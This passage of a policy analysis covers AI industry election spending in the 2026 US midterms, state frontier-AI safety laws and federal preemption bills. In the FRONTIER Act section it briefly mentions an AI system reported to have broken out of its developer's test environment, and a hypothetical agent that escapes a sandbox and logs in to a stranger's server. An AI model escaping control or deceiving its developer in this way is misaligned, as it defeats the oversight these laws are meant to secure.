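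- **Republican primaries.** Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who supported a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin, partly because of it. A similar defeat over AI would frighten other Republicans. If a serious candidate for the party's 2028 presidential nomination campaigned for binding AI rules and did well, Republican voters would have a leader to follow in the other direction.

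## Whether industry money outweighed public concern in the 2026 elections

A single defeat like Bob Inglis's can frighten a whole party, and in 2024 the cryptocurrency industry set out to cause such defeats. It worked mainly through Fairshake, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them). In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) writes that the industry built a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules, and spent the rest on allies and possible allies in both parties. GZERO Media credits Fairshake with helping to elect more than 50 candidates. Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who lost his seat that year. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said afterwards that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your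 career."

The ads could influence senators without changing voters' minds about crypto. Fortune (2024) reported that in battleground races they did not mention crypto at all. Voters could turn against a senator for some other reason, and other senators would still know who had paid for the ads and why. If one expensive defeat persuades ten other members to drop a bill, the industry gains ten votes without spending anything on those members. This works only if they believe that the money caused the defeat. Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024 and Sherrod Brown lost by less than four, so Brown might well have lost without Fairshake's ads.

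### Two networks with AI money

Leading the Future, the first large super PAC for AI, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. The network supports candidates who want a "national regulatory framework" for AI, a phrase NOTUS calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

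Public First, which wants tighter rules, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only donor the nonprofit had disclosed. Sledge writes that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that the money not go to elections. This condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for staff and lobbying frees other donors' money for campaign ads.

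By late June, groups that favored tighter AI rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, and groups that favored lighter rules had spent $22 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). AI money was paying for both sides, so the elections were not simply a contest between the industry and a worried public.

### The fight over Alex Bores

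The two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) to support or oppose Alex Bores. Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state legislature. Leading the Future had made him its first target.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23. His defeat differed from Sherrod Brown's because he had more AI money behind him than against him. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to beat him. Stan puts Public First's spending in his favor at about $15 million, while Rogelberg's figure of $19 million covers all the groups that wanted stronger safeguards. The winner, Micah Lasher, was the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my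 cues from either of you." The RAISE Act's sponsor had lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but Manhattan's likely next congressman also wanted to regulate AI.

Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology group that courts Democrats, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Bores thought the signal had failed. "They set out to make people afraid to stand up to them," he said in a statement carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026), and he argued that they had instead found people ready to push back. Bores had lost his race and had reason to say this, but later events mostly support him. Dozens of members of Congress called for action on AI in September. Sledge wrote in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that general-election candidates were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI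 safety. However, if any members quietly dropped bills out of fear, there would be no trace of it.

Even the effect of the ads on Manhattan voters is unclear. During the campaign, each network gave Transformer a poll that supposedly showed its ads were working, but the results were starkly different, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

Leading the Future did better in quieter primaries. In March it spent between $500,000 and $750,000 on each of three Republicans in Texas and North Carolina, and all three came out ahead, though one also had Trump's endorsement (Axios, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026). Two weeks later, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost (Brown, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*, 2026).

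### The results in November

In late October, Leading the Future had $34 million but had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. By the end it had spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The competitive race it spent the most on was the Senate election in South Carolina, where its affiliates backed the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

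The figures below come mainly from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published in White's newsletter Citation Needed. Super PACs must report late spending on candidates within a day, so totals from early November should be nearly complete, though corrections can change them.

| Race | AI money | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's affiliates | Democrat |
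| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from the conservative Alliance for a Better Future | Democrat |
| Alabama's 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from the Alliance for a Better Future | Democrat |
| North Carolina's 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; later $612,000 against her, from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance | Democrat |
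| Colorado's 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | Republican |

A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the ad funders' views do. Public First backed a Republican who lost in Alabama and opposed one who lost in Colorado. Rogers, who had come out in favor of slowing AI development, also lost.

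Public First nevertheless called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." The Center for AI Safety's newsletter noted that Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports AI and data center regulation, won all six of its races (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*). Crypto's record is a reason to be careful with such win counts. The crypto committee Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half its money went to the losing side, including what it spent to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

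### Why two counts of the money disagree

Five days before the election, Sledge reported that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The day after the election, White wrote that nearly three-quarters of AI and crypto money had gone to competitive races. Both can be right because they counted different things.

| | Sledge, The Intercept | White, Citation Needed |
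|---|---|---|
| Whose money | AI groups | AI and crypto groups |
| Up to when | Late October | Election day |
| Races that count | Contested general elections | Competitive primaries and general elections |
| Share of what | All direct spending, primaries included | All spending, primaries included |

Most of the industry money came from crypto, which accounted for about $170 million of White's $250 million total, while AI accounted for about $79 million. White reports in *Election results* that the two industries spent $92.4 million on general-election races that forecasters rated a toss-up or leaning to one party. Crypto groups' spending on two Senate races, about $64 million in Ohio and $13.5 million in Nebraska, made up roughly four-fifths of that $92.4 million.

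Most of the remaining difference between White's and Sledge's figures comes from primaries. The $92.4 million is only 37 percent of $250 million, so White's three-quarters evidently includes competitive primaries. White would count the Bores race as competitive, but in Sledge's calculation it only adds to the total, which lowers the general-election share.

South Carolina's share of the spending depends on which total is used. If Leading the Future spent $4.8 million there and about $10 million on the whole general election, nearly half of its general-election money went to a competitive race. But $4.8 million is only 6 percent of what all AI super PACs spent during the cycle. Both shares are slightly too high because some of the money paid for Graham's primary runoff.

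Both counts may also miss some of the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, mentions more than $30 million that the network sent through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that the practice breaks federal disclosure rules.

Sledge's sources think the AI groups held back on spending in the autumn because they had realized how unpopular AI was. Crypto groups followed the same model and did not hold back, which supports that explanation. But a group that mainly wants allies in Congress has reason to spend early anyway, because the primary decides who wins a safe seat.

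### What voters were reacting to

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered in the election. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than 0.5 percent of respondents put AI or data centers first in an October *New York Times*/Siena poll that let people name any issue. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican polling firm Cygnal found after the election that AI had driven 1 percent of votes, fewer than any other option. Yet in a poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) based its headline on a similar finding.

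The gap comes mostly from differences in the questions. Voters can call several issues major factors but can rank only one first, and more people in the 56 percent poll named corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. That poll's question also combined AI with data centers, so it counted people who had no opinion about AI but did not want a data center near their home.

The evidence is clearest on data centers. Voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. These places were not typical, since a town usually votes on a data center only after someone has proposed one and opponents have organized. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that large majorities of voters opposed building one in their own community. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to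 NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the advocacy group behind the poll, has an interest in persuading candidates of that result.

Democratic campaigns treated AI largely as a question of who pays and who profits. The party's published ad suggestions mentioned AI or data centers in almost half of the key battleground House races, and focused on Republicans who had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers. Hashim and his colleagues think AI fed into broader worries about electricity bills, lost jobs and corruption. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a *Newsweek* event that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control" and were not angry about one specific thing.

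Extinction barely appeared in the campaign, though one ad in Montana featured Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause it. Warnings about extinction may have had an indirect effect, because someone who heard in September that AI could kill everybody might have been more willing to vote against a data center in November. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that AI executives' public warnings about jobs and other risks had added to people's anxiety. But nobody measured how much such warnings contributed to the vote against data centers.

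The national swing toward Democrats makes it even harder to find any effect of AI on who won. Franzen reports that Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. AI groups had spent $81,000 on the Republican in Kansas and more than $4 million on the one in South Carolina, and both lost. White lists no AI money in the Texas Senate race, which Democrats also won. These three results give little sign that the money helped the Republicans or that the backlash against it hurt them.

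In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects the new Congress to pass strong AI legislation but still does not think AI decided how people voted for Congress. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small group of intense voters can still matter. He is right about close races, because if 1 percent of voters switch from one party to the other over AI, the margin changes by two percentage points.

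### How to isolate the effect of AI

Researchers could start with existing election results, comparing the swing to the Democrats in precincts that voted on a data center with the swing in similar precincts nearby that had no such vote. If the two swings were the same, anger about data centers probably did not carry over into the vote for Congress. But towns that attract data centers differ from their neighbors in land prices and power lines, and perhaps in politics, so the comparison would be imperfect.

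A field experiment would be better. Before the 2028 election, researchers could randomly divide 400 precincts into four groups of 100. Households in three of the groups would get mail criticizing the same party's candidates, with one group's mail about data centers and electricity bills, another's about jobs, and the third's about the danger of extinction. The fourth group would get no mail. A national swing would affect all four groups about equally, so it would cancel out when they were compared. If precinct results typically miss their forecast by about four points, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 1.6 points between two groups.

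That may not be precise enough. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that, on average, campaign contact changes almost nobody's choice in an American general election. Detecting an effect of half a point would require about 1,000 precincts in each group, which would take around 10 congressional districts. Sending three mailings to about two million households, at 60 cents per piece, would cost about $4 million, half of what Leading the Future spent against Bores.

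## Whether alarm leaves binding law behind

The most binding US rules to come from the catastrophic-risk argument are state laws, and they did not come out of a moment of alarm in Washington. New York, California and Illinois all passed laws meant to prevent AI catastrophes before Jacob Coxon resigned. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, when federal officials had stopped talking about extinction. The New York law that made Alex Bores a target takes effect on January 1, 2027, even though he lost his race for Congress.

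### What California and New York cut

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to set up safety protocols, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill also required annual outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty could be 10 percent of the developer's spending on computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

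The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. In August, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the penalty for perjury on industry advice, according to Maria Bustamante, who followed the bill for a European legal database. The senate then approved the milder version only 30 to 9, so the concessions evidently did not win over the bill's opponents.

Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Exactly a year later, on September 29, 2025, he signed Wiener's SB 53, which also singles out models by size, using the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 computing operations. Size therefore can't have been his decisive objection. The two bills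 differed much more in the duties they imposed than in their thresholds.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what Wiener left out of his second bill, including the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the audits. The law mostly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a yearly account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it is deployed, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and refrain from punishing employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of annual sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year.

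SB 53 is stronger in what it counts as a danger. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. California wrote loss of control into law three months after the Commerce Department left it off its list. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This requirement covers the kind of unreleased model that worried employees of Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026, but California cannot use the summaries to order a company to stop.

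New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required annual audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed the ban, the audits and the special protection for whistleblowers, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. But they also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, and large developers must register with it and pay toward its costs.

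| Law | Limit on training or release | Outside audit | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safeguards and shutdown ability before training | Yearly | 72 hours | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 | None | None | 15 days | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as passed | No release at unreasonable risk | Yearly | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Rewritten before it took effect |
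| RAISE Act, as amended | Registration only | None | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 |

Both states removed the provisions that could have stopped a model and kept those that make companies describe what they are doing. Audits soon returned in Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, it resembles the other two laws but requires annual independent audits of large developers. The legislature acted after Claude Mythos had shown what a frontier model could do to software, which may have helped the bill pass. Illinois also had less to lose than California, which was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's veto message.

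### Why both camps bargain over preemption

AI companies don't want to follow different rules in 50 states. Congress can prevent this by overriding state laws with a federal one, which is called preemption. Safety advocates can accept preemption if the federal law is strong enough, so the two sides could make a deal. State laws give the advocates their bargaining power, because companies that face no rules have little reason to ask for a national law.

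A federal law can set either a ceiling or a floor for state rules. Suppose Congress gives developers 72 hours to report that a model has escaped, and California later requires a report within 24. A federal ceiling would void California's rule, but a floor would leave it in force, so developers would have to meet the 24-hour deadline too and the industry would gain very little from having a national law.

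New York copied California's approach, which IAPP's *The new frontier* calls an example of the "Sacramento Effect," in which other places adopt California's rules. A developer that complies with SB 53 has already done most of what New York requires, so on catastrophic risk the complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker than it sounds. This could make companies less willing to accept a strict federal law in exchange for getting rid of the state ones, but it also gives Congress a text that large developers already follow.

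### Which concerns defeated the moratorium

The industry's first big attempt at preemption offered safety advocates nothing in return. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and budget bill, with no federal rules to replace the state ones. Under the Senate version, states that enforced their AI laws risked losing federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that David Sacks supported it.

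Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz that let states protect children online and artists' likenesses, according to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025). Critics said the exceptions were too weak. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers," according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1.

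That count exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. Amendments to the budget bill needed only a simple majority, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, four Republicans could defeat it. Once Blackburn switched sides, the result was hardly in doubt, and few senators had any reason to go on record for the losing side.

Blackburn explained her reasons a week later in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025). She wrote about sexual images of children, copyright, and a Tennessee law that stops AI from imitating musicians' voices. She also noted that 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had spoken out against the moratorium. She did not mention catastrophe. The Daily Caller News Foundation likewise reported that the Republican objections were about children, artists and states' rights.

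The failed compromise is better evidence than what senators said afterwards, because it shows what the negotiators thought they had to concede. They exempted laws protecting children and artists, but not laws on catastrophic risk. No state had a frontier safety law to defend yet, so catastrophic risk could hardly have been the main issue. The vote still helped people who fear it, because if the moratorium had passed, California would have had to risk federal money to enforce SB 53.

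### The December order

Cruz kept trying, and told Fox News later in 2025 that talks were continuing but that "it is the White House that is driving." Congress left preemption out of that year's defense bill, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* describes its mandate). He also asked for a list of "onerous" state laws and a proposal for Congress. The proposal was to exempt state laws on child safety, which suggests the White House had learned from what happened in July.

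In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Trump's order had named no other state law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). After Illinois acted that summer, KPMG was still unsure whether the administration would challenge any of the three frontier laws. Those laws may be a less attractive target because they deal with weapons and runaway software, whereas Republicans had objected to discrimination rules for years.

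### What Congress offered in exchange

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft on June 4, 2026, was a more serious trade. It would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. In return, it would have put most of the state frontier rules into federal law and required large developers to hire federally licensed auditors every six months. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that many state laws don't separate the development of a model from its use. The draft might therefore also have blocked a chatbot law that required changes to a model's training.

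Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding state laws.

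Seven weeks later Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which improved the offer. It would block only state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which means mainly the California, New York and Illinois laws. Laws protecting minors would survive. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with a company's size:

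- Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents.
- A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI within three years publishes a safety framework and undergoes a yearly audit.
- One that has spent at least $10 billion keeps a licensed verifier, which can inspect its unredacted records at any time.

(The two higher tiers also have revenue thresholds, of $50 million and $5 billion.)

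The FRONTIER Act's incident rule is stricter than California's. In California, loss of control counts only if it causes serious harm. If an agent left its test environment and logged in to a stranger's server without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it there only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the loss of control would be enough. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors also shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, connected the bill to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week. The sponsors had almost finished the bill when the incident happened, which is the kind of preparation Kingdon would have advised.

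The bill would let the Commerce Department suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the department made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. This limit gives developers a reason to support the bill, since in June the administration forced Anthropic to switch off two models with a directive it never published. An administration could still restrict a model on other grounds, such as export control.

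The weakest part of the bill may be the standard that verifiers apply. They must judge whether a company has reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $500 billion to the public and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a million deaths. The Transportation Department values a life at $13 million. At that value, the expected loss is $13 billion and the model passes easily. If the same one-in-1,000 chance is of human extinction, the expected loss is about $100 trillion and the model fails. The verifier would therefore have to settle the dispute between Marc Andreessen and Evan Hubinger over extinction risk.

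Safety experts were more favorable this time. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. But as of September, the bill had not advanced beyond a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar had promised on July 30 that she and Majority Leader John Thune would advance a bill right after the August recess, according to *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026). So the Senate bill was not a response to Coxon either, though he made it more urgent. Two days after the resignation, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said, "The AI policy window is open, for now," according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026).

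The senators' draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to appeal in federal court, and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relaying a Reuters report). Cruz said he was working on biological and nuclear threats. If the final text covers only those, it will leave out the danger Coxon warned about.

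Talks later stalled over objections from Anthropic, Punchbowl News reported, according to a Newsquawk summary. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and opposed giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. The sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted to blame Anthropic. If the account is right, Anthropic helped hold up a bill with the kind of blocking power its CEO, Dario Amodei, had called for in June. But the department's treatment of Anthropic's models that month gives the company a legitimate reason to care about how the power works.

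On November 19, after the election, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The act would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling," meaning that states could go further.

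| Proposal | Duties on developers | Federal power to stop a model | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | None | None | Blocked for five to ten years |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Disclosure, licensed auditors | Court injunctions for violations | Blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Disclosure, audits, permanent verifier for the largest | Temporary emergency orders | Blocked |
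| Senate draft (September 2026) | Duty of care | Can block a release | Blocked |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | Disclosure, outside checks | Emergency authority | Kept, and states may go further |

In the 14 months between the moratorium's defeat and the Senate draft, the federal regulation offered in exchange for preemption grew from nothing to a power to block models. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors now propose to adopt the federal rules without preempting state law. Even with Democrats in control of both chambers, they will need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and giving up preemption would remove the main thing they can offer the industry's allies.

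### What became of the nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched for disarmament in New York on June 12, 1982, and nine of the ten states that voted on a freeze that year approved it. No campaign about AI has come close to these numbers.

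The nuclear freeze movement produced very little law. In May 1983 the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but three weeks later it voted to fund tests of the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. Walter Mondale endorsed it in his 1984 presidential campaign and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan. By 1987 the Freeze campaign had merged with an older peace group.

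Scholars disagree about how much the nuclear freeze movement achieved. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives antinuclear movements around the world much of the credit for Reagan's turn toward arms control and for the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, makes a narrower claim in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), that protest helped push a reluctant administration into negotiations. David Meyer, in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), describes how politicians took up the freeze, turned it into support for ordinary arms control, and so calmed the movement without accepting its demand.

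Knopf's claim is easier to defend than Wittner's. Reagan had his own horror of nuclear war, and the 1987 treaty depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power only in 1985, after the American movement had peaked. It is hard to know what Reagan would have signed without the protests. Congress, however, kept using methods that did not require mass protest. In 1985 it capped the MX at 50 missiles in existing silos and stopped tests of an antisatellite weapon against targets in space, and in 1992 it passed a moratorium on nuclear tests.

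Those votes were possible because the government owned the weapons, and Congress could stop a program by refusing to fund it. Congress can't stop a private company's training run that way. It has to impose a new duty, and the company stays free if Congress does nothing. This makes federal law harder to get for AI than it was for missiles. But people who fear AI can turn to the states when Congress loses interest, because California can regulate OpenAI in a way that no state could regulate an MX missile.

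### Which legal forms survive a loss of attention

The White House Accord is a pledge, so it will last only as long as companies find it worth keeping. Executive orders bind officials, but a president can revoke them at any time. Biden's lasted less than 15 months, and a Democratic president taking office in January 2029 could revoke Trump's order against state laws just as easily.

Agencies are more durable, as Peters and Hogwood would have predicted, though mainly their staff and buildings may survive. The AI Safety Institute outlasted the administration that created it, but under another name and without any instruction to address models that evade control. No statute had fixed its purpose, so a cabinet secretary could change that purpose with an announcement.

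Statutes are the most durable form, because repealing them takes a majority. SB 53 shows that a statute can arrive long after the alarm behind it. Its predecessor, SB 1047, came out of the worries of 2023. After vetoing that bill, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, which wrote a report. Wiener then introduced SB 53, and Newsom signed it at a time when Washington had turned to other concerns. Some details should help these laws last. New York's office collects fees from the companies it oversees, so a legislature that has lost interest can less easily cut off its funding. From January 2027, California must publish annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, even if no one requests them.

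New York's statute still lost its audits and its ban before it took effect, and a single section of a federal law could override any of the three state laws. The best test of durability in the next Congress will therefore be the first recorded vote on a frontier bill that overrides them. Every pending bill dies when the new Congress convenes on January 3, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it, this time without Houchin's escaped AI system in the week's news.

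By the time such a bill reaches the floor, the September alarm will be months old, and negotiators will be looking for things to cut. If the override passes with audits and the power to suspend a model, advocates will have traded three modest laws for a stronger one. If negotiators keep the override but cut the other two, as California and New York cut their strictest provisions, the federal law will require less of developers than Illinois already does.
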